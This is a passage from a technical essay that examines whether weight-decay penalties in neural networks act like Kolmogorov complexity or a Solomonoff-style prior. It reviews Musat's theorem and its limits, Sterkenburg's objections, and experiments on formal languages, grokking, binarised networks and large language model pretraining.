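The penalty for a 1,000-bit function is 3,000 bits, three times its complexity, but the extra 2,000 bits are negligible in a total of a billion. Among functions of complexity up to B, the difference stays below 2% of B, and below 1% for B = 10^18. This percentage tends to zero as B grows.

The proof shows that this error becomes negligible compared with B for every function of complexity up to 2B. A function more complex than 2B would have a penalty of almost 2B, which is more than the loss plus penalty of f*, so it cannot be the function f̂ that minimises that sum. The penalty and K therefore nearly agree for both f* and f̂. Minimising the loss plus penalty then nearly minimises the loss plus K, and the ratio of f̂'s two-part description length to B tends to 1 as the training sets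 grow.

For ternary weights, where δ is 1, every non-zero weight adds log₂ B bits to the penalty, which is roughly the length of its address in a sparse list. For the random picture labels, which take 166,000 bits, log₂ B is about 17, so a non-zero weight has to shorten the description of the labels by at least 17 bits to offset its penalty.

B is uncomputable because K is, but λ depends only on the logarithm of B, so a rough estimate is enough. Musat's result holds for any estimate B̂ for which log₂ B̂ / log₂ B tends to 1. If B is a billion, an estimate of two billion raises λ by about 3%, and an estimate a thousand times too large raises it by a third. The length of the raw labels is a natural first guess. If the 166,000 bits of labels have a 20,000-bit description, that guess gives λ = 17.3 instead of the correct 14.3.

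An estimate of √B would be too crude, since it would halve λ however large B became. Even then, by the same argument, if λ is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total description is at most about twice as long as the shortest.

The result compares total lengths, so f̂ and f* may be different functions. Their probabilities can also differ greatly even when the ratio of lengths is close to 1. If B is a billion bits and f̂ achieves 1.01 billion, f̂ is less probable than f* under the universal prior by a factor of 2^10,000,000.

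The result also needs B to grow without limit. If one fixed program generates all the labels without noise, B never exceeds roughly the length of that program, so the theorem doesn't apply. With noisy labels, B grows with the amount of data. (Musat assumes that K(f*) grows, but the proof uses this only to make B grow.)

Finally, the minimum is taken over all network sizes and weight settings, and the calibration relies on the equivalence theorem, which converges slowly. On a grid with δ = 1/128 and p = 2, λ is 16,384 × log₂ B. For a trillion-bit program, the L_2 weight norm of Musat's construction is more than 3,000 times what the limiting formula predicts, so the penalty would exceed K(f) by about the same factor. Another network might have a smaller norm, but at realistic sizes nothing guarantees that this λ gives a penalty close to K(f).

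### Adding up the whole prior

The May 2026 version of Musat's paper made a much stronger claim, that the prior implied by weight decay matches Solomonoff's up to a polynomial factor. It gave each looped network θ a weight of 2^(−‖θ‖₂²) and defined Q(s) as the total weight of all networks that print the string s. Musat argued that −log₂ Q(s) lies between K(s)/(c log₂ K(s)) and K(s) + c′, for constants c and c′.

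Even on its own terms, the match was loose. With c = 1 and c′ = 0, a string with a complexity of 1,000 bits could have a weight anywhere from 2^(−1,000) to 2^(−100). "Polynomial" meant polynomial in 2^K(s), so a weight of 1 would also be within such a factor.

The proof also contained a mistake. To bound Q(s) from above, Musat summed the contributions of all networks with N non-zero entries, for every N from the minimum upwards, and assumed that the first term dominates. With ternary weights, each network with N non-zero entries contributes 2^(−N), but there are at least about 2^(N log₂ N) of these networks, so the terms grow with N. The term for N = 1,000 is at least about 2^8,966, and the term for N = 2,000 is at least about 2^19,932. Restricting the sum to networks that print s doesn't help, because we can add any number of useless weights to a network without changing what it prints.

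Musat dropped the claim in the November version. One way to avoid the problem of useless weights is to count each function once and give it a mass of β^(−N), where N is the fewest non-zero weights in any network that computes it and β is a constant above 1. This prior also fails, because its total mass is infinite. Musat's method of storing programs in the positions of weights fits any n-bit program into about n/log₂ n non-zero weights. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and printing each one is a different function. Setting n = N log₂ N gives about 2^(N log₂ N), or N^N, functions that need about N non-zero weights. Their combined mass is about N^N × β^(−N) = (N/β)^N, which grows without bound as N increases.

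For β = 1,000, the combined weight of the functions with a given N is about 2^(−500) at N = 500, 1 at N = 1,000, 2^2,000 at N = 2,000, and 2^8,000 at N = 4,000. A larger β only moves this rapid growth to larger N. The weights therefore have no finite sum and cannot be normalized into probabilities.

A cap on the size of the networks makes the sum finite but puts nearly all the probability on the largest ones. With β = 2 and a cap of 1,000 non-zero weights, the functions that need all 1,000 have more than 1,300 times the total probability of those that need 999. Most of these functions are nearly as complex as the cap allows, so a random draw from this prior would usually give a very complex function.

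Training data don't fix the prior either. A program can store the correct training answers by adding a fixed amount to its length, so for large N, far more than β^N functions still agree with all the data.

The result about the best single network still holds because it compares functions one at a time. For ternary weights, the calibration λ = log₂ B means β = B. Each function that needs more than B non-zero weights is then far less probable than f*, although the total weight of all such functions is infinite.

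A prior can have a finite sum if the penalty for a weight of a given size grows with the size of the network. Weight decay applies the same penalty in every network, but the sparse-list code behind the Occam bound has a length of about N log₂ N, so each weight takes more bits in a larger network. By the equivalence theorem, the smallest value of N log₂ N for a function is also close to K(f) in the limit, without any calibration to the data.

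### Drawing the weights independently

A Gaussian prior treats the weights as independent draws. This suggests another way to define a prior over functions, in which we draw every weight in a fixed layout at random, see which function the network computes, and then let the layout grow. Musat considers looped transformers with weights on a grid. All weights in a layout have the same distribution, which may differ between layouts. The outcome depends on whether the expected number of non-zero weights, μ, grows without limit.

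If weight decay acts as a universal prior, the chance of a weight norm below any fixed limit tends to zero as the layouts grow. For example, suppose each weight is independently 0, 1 or −1 with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which is the prior 2^(−w²) for a single weight. Then half the weights are non-zero on average, or 500,000 in a layout with a million. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of getting fewer than half the expected number μ is at most 4/μ, or 0.0008% here.

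If μ, the average number of non-zero weights, is to stay finite as the layout grows, non-zero weights must become rarer, and then they almost never connect. A network can print a symbol or halt only if some number in its internal state has both a non-zero weight leading into it and a non-zero weight reading it out. Musat shows that with d possible weights, the probability of this is at most 2μ²/d. With an average of 1,000 non-zero weights among a billion, this bound is 0.2%, so at least 99.8% of such networks never print anything and never stop, whatever the input.

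The proposition doesn't rule out every prior over weights. If we choose N first and then the positions and values, the weights are no longer independent, and the resulting prior can be valid and give small working networks a fair share of the probability. But weight decay doesn't imply this prior.

### What random feedforward networks compute

Feedforward networks produce an output whatever their weights. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks with random weights strongly favour simple functions. The probability P(f) of drawing a function f was at most about 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), where a and b are constants and K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. But the strength of this preference was hard to change, so it was unclear whether it or some other property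 of the networks made them generalise.

Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of a network's preference for simple functions by varying the scale of its weights. They used networks with ten layers, 40 neurons in each hidden layer and the tanh activation, which squeezes every signal into the range from −1 to 1. The networks took seven binary inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew the weights 100 million times from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ_w, and estimated the complexity of each list with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. When σ_w is large, a tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

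With σ_w = 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K̃), while the number of functions with a given complexity grows as 2^K̃, so the networks were about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. The prior β^(−N) does not achieve this balance, because the number of functions with count N grows faster than any β^N. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that the networks nearly always produced them.

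Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and choosing one uniformly at random does no better than guessing. The σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The most common solution found by the σ_w = 1 networks was usually simpler than the true function, while the σ_w = 8 networks tended to find solutions more complex than it.

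In another experiment with 100 training inputs, they discarded all functions above a chosen complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the true function. As the limit rose, the errors of the uniform random choice grew linearly, as the Occam bound for exact fits would suggest. The errors of the σ_w = 1 networks barely changed, because these networks hardly ever produced complex functions. In 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 networks produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks produced none below it.

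These results offer mixed support for weight decay. A stronger penalty on squared weights corresponds to a narrower Gaussian, which favoured simpler functions in tanh networks but made almost no difference in ReLU networks. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, halving every weight rescales its output without changing any yes-or-no answer. The preference for simple functions in ReLU networks must therefore come mostly from how the architecture maps weights to functions, and very little from the size of the weights.

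### A simple function that random weights almost never produce

For any method of drawing weights that a short program can carry out, K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus a constant, so any function that comes up often must be simple. But a simple function, such as copying the input, can still be very improbable.

A program that copies a string of bits is very short, whatever the length of the string, but a typical scrambling of 1,000 bits takes about 8,500 bits to describe. The universal prior therefore gives copying a far larger probability than it gives a typical scrambling. Suppose instead that a fully connected feedforward network has 1,000 binary inputs and 1,000 outputs, and that all its weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Nothing in this network links the first input to the first output, so it is exactly as likely to copy its input as to return the bits in any other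 fixed order. There are 1,000! possible orders, or about 2^8,529, so the probability of copying is at most 2^(−8,529). The smallest weight norm with which a fully connected network can copy its input is also the same as the smallest for any scrambling.

The same difficulty arises in training. When such a network learns to copy binary numbers from odd numbers only, the last bit is 1 in every example. The data therefore fit "copy the last bit" and "always answer 1" equally well, and the network typically doesn't generalise to even numbers. Similarly, recognising palindromes is hard because the network is as likely to compare any other pairs of positions as the correct ones. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, which removes this obstacle to copying.

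Random weights may still favour small networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide feedforward network, functions that a much narrower network can compute occupy a disproportionately large region of weight space. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these functions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a narrow network is closely related to a short program but not identical to one, and they leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs.

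### Simple under which code?

Sterkenburg argues that even if a network's prior followed 2^(−K̃) perfectly, with K̃ computed by a good compression program, this wouldn't connect the network to a uniquely correct prior, because every prior is a preference for short descriptions under some code.

Sterkenburg applies this objection to Mingard and colleagues. Their networks' prior resembles a popular compression algorithm and tends to suit real data, which Sterkenburg finds interesting. But treating it as a proxy for "the" universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". Sterkenburg would rather ask which kinds of data suit this prior and which don't.

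Sterkenburg shows that any computable method of prediction approximates Solomonoff's universal prior, because one can design a universal machine that, within a given limit on its running time, runs only that method. The usual defence, that learning systems only approximate this prior, therefore places no restriction on a network unless somebody also justifies the choice of machine.

The choice of machine matters much more for a prior than for the best single network. Suppose changing the machine adds 1,000 bits to K(f). In Musat's result about total description length, those bits become negligible relative to B as B grows, but in a prior they can change the ratio between two functions' probabilities by a factor of 2^1,000. So even if the claim in Musat's May paper had been right, weight decay would have matched one of many universal priors, which can assign vastly different probabilities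 to the same function.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the universal prior's success. Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted mixture of other predictors. If a mixture gives one of its members a starting weight of 2^(−100), its total loss on any data exceeds that member's by at most 100 bits, because the mixture assigns the data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the member does. A bound of this kind holds for any positive weights, whether or not the simplest predictors get the largest ones. The weights only determine the size of the bound for each member.

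No computable predictor has this guarantee either. Sterkenburg adapts an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given a computable predictor, we build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit at every step, but a short program that runs the predictor and picks those bits can predict the whole sequence perfectly. The argument applies to any network of fixed size that runs for a limited time, however we choose its weights.

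One response is to limit the computation and accept a weaker guarantee. *From SLT to AIT*, a LessWrong essay, adapts Solomonoff's method to the usual task of predicting labels from inputs. It then defines a version that a computer can run and derives an error bound for it. This weaker bound still depends somewhat less on the choice of universal machine than one might fear. The longer-term aim is to describe Bayesian learning in neural networks in terms of programs.

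Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to what the learner already knows. They use a universal machine with a second input tape, called an oracle, that contains all this information, which might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. If the learner prefers a different programming language, the tape already contains an interpreter for it, and a program needs only a short instruction to find it. The choice of machine therefore makes little difference compared with the information on the tape.

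More material on the tape isn't always better. Ebtekar and colleagues use Jorge Luis Borges's example of a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Such a library would be useless as a source of information, because directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

Ebtekar and colleagues' main theorem limits how much any rival predictor can gain over Solomonoff's method with this tape. The rival's advantage in total loss is at most the number of bits by which access to its code would shorten the learner's description of the data, plus a constant. For example, a rival whose code contains 1,000 otherwise unpredictable answers from the test can gain about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code contains an endless supply of random digits unrelated to the data gains almost nothing, even though its code is infinitely long. They also prove that no short program can create the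 information that gives a rival its advantage, even with the help of random numbers.

This is a good answer to why anyone should prefer one code to another. A learner can prefer short programs without evidence that the world is simple, because no method it could realistically use would do much better. But the guarantee applies to a predictor that no computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any computable predictor can lose by an unlimited amount to a rival that confidently predicts the opposite, which is the weakness Putnam identified.

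The idea that simplicity depends on the learner can also lead to predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a neural network as if it chose the shortest two-part description of its training labels, and notes that the length of a description depends on what the learning algorithm already contains. Suppose a network must classify handwritten digits whose colour is a partly reliable clue, and that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule gives the shorter total below 24,500 examples, and the shape rule does above that. If the network can already recognise shapes before training, so that the shape rule takes only 500 bits, the change comes at 2,000 examples.

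Marty and colleagues estimated the description lengths of competing rules on coloured digits of this kind. The features that trained networks used changed from one kind of rule to another in the order these estimates predicted. Sterkenburg's objection has less force here because the researchers checked their estimates against the networks' behaviour. But the estimated code lengths are specific to a particular learner, so their agreement with its behaviour is not evidence of a universal prior.

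Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that, for neural networks, the information on the tape might be a set of common computing operations if the network is untrained, or the earlier training data if it is already trained. They see signs that modern networks favour programs that are short relative to this information, and they mention Jacot's weighted norm as one possible mechanism, but they add that nobody yet knows whether the optimisation methods used in practice minimise that norm.

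## What experiments on trained networks show

Musat's theorem leaves open whether small weights and short descriptions go together in trained networks. A few groups have studied this by training networks under different penalties and measuring the resulting networks.

### Six small languages

Abudy and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In aⁿbⁿ, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds an equal run of c's. Dyck-1 consists of correctly nested brackets of one kind, and Dyck-2 uses two kinds. Arithmetic consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and Toy English consists of sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

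For each language they had a network that already predicts as well as possible. On aⁿbⁿ, this network gives a 70% chance to another a and 30% to the first b while the a's continue, then predicts the rest of the string without error. Its loss averages 2.94 bits per string because the length of each string is random. The *test gap* is the percentage by which a network's loss on the test strings exceeds the optimum. For aⁿbⁿ, the test strings have up to 1,000 more a's than the longest training string.

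A genetic algorithm then started from a population that included the perfect network, and mutated units, connections and weights for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. It minimised the number of bits needed to encode 500 training strings using the network's predictions, plus a second term. This term was either the network's description length (MDL), with every weight written as a short fraction, or an L_1 or L_2 penalty on its weights. Further runs had no second term, only a cap on description length at three times the perfect network's. The table gives each final network's description length in bits, with its test gap in brackets.

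| Language | Perfect network | MDL | L_1 | L_2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
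| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The networks evolved under L_1 or L_2 take 1.5 to 10 times as many bits as those evolved under MDL, and on every language they generalise worse. The norm penalties weren't useless, though. L_1 gave a smaller test gap than no penalty on five of the six languages, and L_2 on four. (A gap can be slightly negative because the test set is finite.)

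A network with a small gap can also make a serious error. On aⁿbⁿ, the L_1 network assigned zero probability to a symbol that came next, which makes its true loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10^(−10) to get a finite score.

The comparison somewhat favours MDL. The perfect network for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search with the MDL objective, and three others came from a group that trained its networks with MDL, so it isn't surprising that MDL kept them. The networks for Arithmetic and Toy English are better evidence for MDL because Abudy and colleagues built them by hand. MDL cut both to less than half their description length with almost no loss of accuracy.

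### Smaller norms, longer descriptions

Abudy and colleagues also recorded the norms of the final networks, whichever penalty had produced them. These are the figures for aⁿbⁿ.

| Network | Description in bits | L_1 cost | L_2 cost | Bits for the training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 139 | 7.00 | 15.00 | 1,532 |
| Evolved with L_1 | 460 | 5.46 | 10.54 | 1,498 |
| Evolved with L_2 | 600 | 5.52 | 2.92 | 1,515 |
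| Evolved with no penalty | 430 | 33.95 | 110.80 | 1,488 |

The L_2 network's description is more than four times as long as the perfect network's, but its L_2 penalty is a fifth as large. It also fits the training strings better, so its regularized loss is lower at any penalty strength. The same is true of L_1, and of both penalties on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Arithmetic and Toy English. The perfect network has a better MDL score than the L_1 network because the L_1 network saves 34 bits on the training strings but takes 321 more to describe.

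On Dyck-1, the strength of the L_1 penalty does matter. The L_1 network has a higher L_1 cost than the perfect one, 25.6 against 7, but it encodes the training strings in 56 fewer bits. A penalty of more than about three bits per unit of L_1 cost would have favored the perfect network.

A second experiment kept the layout fixed and let only the weights and biases change. On aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, the penalty made little difference, and no network had a test gap above 1.3%. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the L_2 cost was about 246,000 for the network evolved without a penalty and 5.8 for the one evolved with L_2, but both had test gaps of 0.1% or less. On Toy English, the penalty still made a large difference. The test gap was 0.8% with MDL, 12.7% with L_1, 39.3% with L_2 and 38.4% with no penalty.

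### Gradient descent from a perfect start

A genetic algorithm is an unusual way to train a network, so Abudy and colleagues repeated the test with gradient descent on the three languages for which they had perfect networks with smooth activations. They started from the perfect weights and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. They left out MDL because its penalty has no gradient to follow. The table shows the test gaps.

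| Language | Before training | No penalty | L_1 | L_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every run moved away from the perfect solution, and the runs with a norm penalty moved further. The penalty strength was 1 throughout, which seems heavy. On aⁿbⁿ, the L_1 run lost about 12 bits of fit on the training strings while lowering the L_1 penalty from 56.9 to 56.2. A weaker penalty would probably have done less damage, but the runs without a penalty suggest it wouldn't have helped.

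The description lengths from these runs are much less informative. On aⁿbⁿ the description grew from 274 bits to between 5,500 and 5,900, about as much without a penalty as with one. The growth comes from the fraction code, because small gradient steps turn short fractions into long ones. Almost any training by gradient descent would have this effect, and rounding the weights afterwards might remove much of it.

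### Why the theorem still stands

These results are evidence against using a trained network's norm to measure its simplicity, but they don't contradict Musat's theorem, which is about the smallest norm for a given function. The evolved networks compute different functions from the perfect network, and another network with smaller weights might compute the same function as the perfect one.

Abudy and colleagues also allowed any fraction as a weight, whereas the theorem requires weights on a fixed grid. If the weights had to be whole numbers, a network with an L_2 penalty of 2.92 could have at most two non-zero weights, so the L_2 solution for aⁿbⁿ couldn't exist in anything like its present form. The theorem also describes a limit, so it can't be used to decide which of two networks is simpler when one takes 139 bits and the other 600.

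In the genetic algorithm experiments, the search found networks that scored better than the perfect one under L_1 and L_2, so a better search wouldn't have recovered the perfect network.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) describes a perfect network for aⁿbⁿ, built by hand from a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, a recurrent unit with gates that control what it remembers. The gates must be almost fully open or shut for the network to keep an accurate count. That takes large inputs, so many of the weights are 127 or a small multiple of it. A weight of 127 takes only 19 bits to describe in the fraction code, but it adds 16,129 to the L_2 penalty.

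They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72 before it began to miscount. Its training loss equals the perfect network's to three digits, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The L_2 cost falls to about 420 near the trained network but never below about 372,000 near the perfect one. Description length instead favors the perfect network, at about 3,900 bits against 5,900 for the trained one.

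Lan and colleagues could only examine two-dimensional slices of the loss around each network, so there may be better solutions outside those slices. Still, counting is a simple function that this kind of network can compute reliably only with large weights. Musat's looped transformer doesn't need large weights, because its hard attention and ReLU units can switch fully on or off with weights of size 1. The relation between norm and simplicity therefore depends on the architecture.

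### Compressed size during grokking

Grokking seems to be a natural test of whether weight decay simplifies a network, because the network's answers on the training set hardly change while its weights do. The usual task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, which gives 12,769 possible questions. A network that memorises the answers to a fifth of them must store about 17,400 bits, while one that has learned the rule needs far fewer.

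DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tracked the compressed size of small transformers during training on tasks of this kind. Compressing the raw weights with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, showed almost nothing, because noise from the random initialization and training takes up most of the file. So they first simplified each network as far as they could without changing its training loss by more than a set tolerance. They rounded the weights, replaced weight matrices with lower-rank ones where that saved space, and compressed the result, which made the files 30 to 40 times smaller.

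Measured this way, compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation kept a high compressed size and never generalised. The pattern was the same at different tolerances but depended on the compression method. With rounding alone, the rise and fall disappeared for networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Much of the simplification must therefore have been in the rank of the matrices, which neither a weight norm nor a non-zero count measures directly.

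DeMoss and colleagues point out that weight decay only narrows the range of a weight's values, so a network can still store detail in the last digits of small weights. Adding noise to the weights during training makes that detail useless.

DeMoss and colleagues combined weight decay with noise and a penalty on *spectral entropy*, which measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread. All the regularised networks grokked, including those with only weight decay, but the networks trained with the combination were the most compressible. They conclude that small norms are one way for a network to be simple and that norms alone can't explain grokking. The paper has no plot of the norm beside the compressed size, so it doesn't show how closely the two move together.

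*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) compares the L_2 norm with the *linear mapping number*. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and this number estimates how many different linear functions the network uses. While the network was compressing, test loss had a roughly linear relation to the linear mapping number and a complicated, non-linear one to the L_2 norm. In one small network, the linear mapping number also showed a switch from one generalizing solution to another, which the norm didn't show.

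The timing can also be misleading. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic under different limits on their weight norm and tracked the *effective rank* of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a list of numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a matrix. A 128 × 113 matrix has 14,464 entries, but if its rank is 12, it can be written as a product of two thin matrices with 2,892 entries in total.

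The rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the networks had generalised. In networks without attention, it was three to five times higher at the moment of grokking than at the end of training. A single measurement can therefore miss large differences between networks. Under two of the norm limits, the ranks at the moment of grokking were about 46 and 48. After long training, the first network's rank was still about 42, because it never fully generalised, and the second's had fallen to about 12.

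In these networks a higher norm limit always went with a lower final rank, the opposite of what one would expect if a small norm meant a simple network. But the relation disappeared in transformers, where the rank correlation was only 0.14, and it reversed when Truong used ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed limit. Truong reports this as a negative result, since no general law links the norm to the rank. The architecture did affect the delay. With a normalisation layer added, 25% of the compression was complete by the time of grokking, compared with 87% without it.

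Weight decay can still cause grokking. Miller and colleagues produced grokking in a linear model with four weights and two training examples. Its inputs were a useful number and three distracting functions of that number. They started the model with almost no weight on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others, so it fitted the examples using the distracting inputs until weight decay shrank their weights. The model never grokked without weight decay, so the penalty clearly caused the generalisation here, but the four weights take about as much space to write down after grokking as before.

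### Networks in which every weight has the same size

In a binarised network, every weight is either 1 or −1. Every L_p penalty therefore equals the number of weights and can't change during training, even if the network's description gets shorter. (The training method keeps a hidden real-valued copy of each weight, which does change, but the network computes with the signs of these copies.)

In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) estimated the complexity of these weights throughout training. Their method relies on strings with short programs coming up often when programs are run at random. Researchers had already run many very small Turing machines and counted how often each short pattern appeared. Machines with five states and two symbols, of which there are about 27 trillion, are roughly the largest that are practical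 to use. A pattern that makes up a share D of the outputs gets an estimated complexity of −log₂ D.

The resulting tables only go up to 4 × 4 blocks, so Sakabe and colleagues cut each weight matrix into blocks of that size. For each distinct block, they added its complexity to the base-2 logarithm of the number of times it occurs, and then summed the results. For example, 100 copies of a block with a complexity of 22 bits together add 28.6 bits to the total, while 100 different blocks of that complexity add 2,200. They compared this estimate with the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each block occurs, not on the patterns inside it.

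The experiment used 200 trained networks for each of 50 combinations of data and architecture. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with training loss from one pass over the data to the next, for one architecture per data set. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Estimated complexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.92–0.94 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.17 |
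| Synthetic waves | 0.71–0.77 | 0.36–0.45 |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.63–0.74 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Digits with shuffled labels | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Random pictures and labels | 0.74–0.79 | 0.75–0.80 |

Sakabe and colleagues report that estimated complexity follows the loss more closely than entropy does when the data have a pattern to learn, but not when the data are noise. They take this as a sign that learning compresses a network's structure in a way that memorising doesn't. The motion-sensor data are an exception that they can't fully explain.

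The last row is a reason for caution about the correlations. Estimated complexity fell with the loss even when there was nothing to learn, and it did so more consistently than for pictures of clothing. Training starts from random signs, which are about as complex as signs can be, so almost any systematic change will lower the estimate while the loss is also falling. The experiment also compares complexity with training loss, not with errors on new data. Because the blocks are so small, the method misses larger patterns and behaves more like entropy as networks grow. On handwritten digits, its lead over entropy shrank from 0.28 in the smallest network to 0.06 in the largest.

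### Weight decay in large language models

The strongest practical evidence for weight decay comes from much larger networks, where these measurements are hard to run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a language model when text is scarce but computing power isn't. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text, going through the text many times. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models overfitted, and the one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million.

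Much stronger weight decay made the loss on held-out text fall steadily as the models grew. The best settings were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the model with 300 million weights and 3.2 for the two largest. At the larger models' peak learning rate, a decay of 0.1 halves an unused weight in about 6,900 steps, and a decay of 3.2 does so in about 220.

One would expect this if the norm limits complexity, since larger models have more room to memorise and need a stronger penalty. Musat's calibration doesn't quite imply it, however, because there the right strength depends on the length of the shortest description of the data, and the data were the same for all four models. The comparison can't be exact anyway, because the training applied weight decay separately from the gradient step.

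Weight decay might also help by improving optimisation, which has nothing to do with simplicity. Large models contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by a constant barely changes the network's output. The effect of a training step therefore depends on how far it moves these weights relative to their size. A rough calculation shows how weight decay affects this ratio. Suppose each step changes every weight by about η, the learning rate, in a random direction. The average squared weight then grows by η² per step, while a decay of strength λ shrinks it by 2ηλ times its value. The two effects balance when the average squared weight is η/(2λ).

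With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a typical weight settles at about 0.07, and each step changes it by 1.4%. With a decay of 3.2, it settles at about 0.0125, and each step changes it by 8%. Stronger weight decay therefore acts much like a higher learning rate. This is the more likely reason for any benefit when a model reads every token only once, because it then has little opportunity to memorise. The models in this study read their text 8 or 16 times and did overfit, so preventing memorisation must have played a part. But larger, noisier steps can also prevent memorisation, and Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate together with the decay. They didn't measure description length, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

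Their other experiments suggest that averaging the predictions of several models, trained from different random starts, works better than using the single most regularised model. The average of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the limit they estimated for a single model of any size. With many models, the best settings had less weight decay and more passes over the text, so each model overfitted more. Averaging many good fits is closer to Solomonoff's method than to picking the shortest program.

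Kim and colleagues then trained one model with 300 million weights to imitate a group of eight models. It kept 83% of the group's improvement and beat the estimated limit for single models trained directly. A network of that size can therefore perform better than the one found by training directly on the same text with carefully tuned weight decay.

### Does a coarser grid strengthen the preference?

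The May version of Musat's paper predicted that coarser weights should strengthen the bias towards simple functions. The November version reports no experiments and doesn't repeat this prediction in its main text. None of the studies above tests it directly, since none trains the same network on several weight grids and compares the results.

Part of the prediction follows from the definition of the penalty. At a fixed penalty strength, a coarser grid increases the penalty for each extra connection. Musat's calibration cancels this difference in the limit, so experimenters would have to tune the penalty strength for each grid to find out whether any of the effect remains.

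The noise used by DeMoss and colleagues acts like a coarser grid. Their most compressible networks had this noise, but they also had the penalty on spectral entropy, so the noise may not be what made them compressible. Sakabe and colleagues suggest that restricting weights to two values may itself push a network towards compressible structure, and that the effect could weaken as the restriction is relaxed. They say they can't verify this without comparing their networks with full-precision ones.

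Such a comparison would have to account for the difficulty of training coarse weights, since a network on a coarse grid may end up simple only because it fitted the data less well. Comparing networks at equal training loss would partly address this. A test of the theorem itself would also need looped transformers whose memory can grow, which none of these experiments used.
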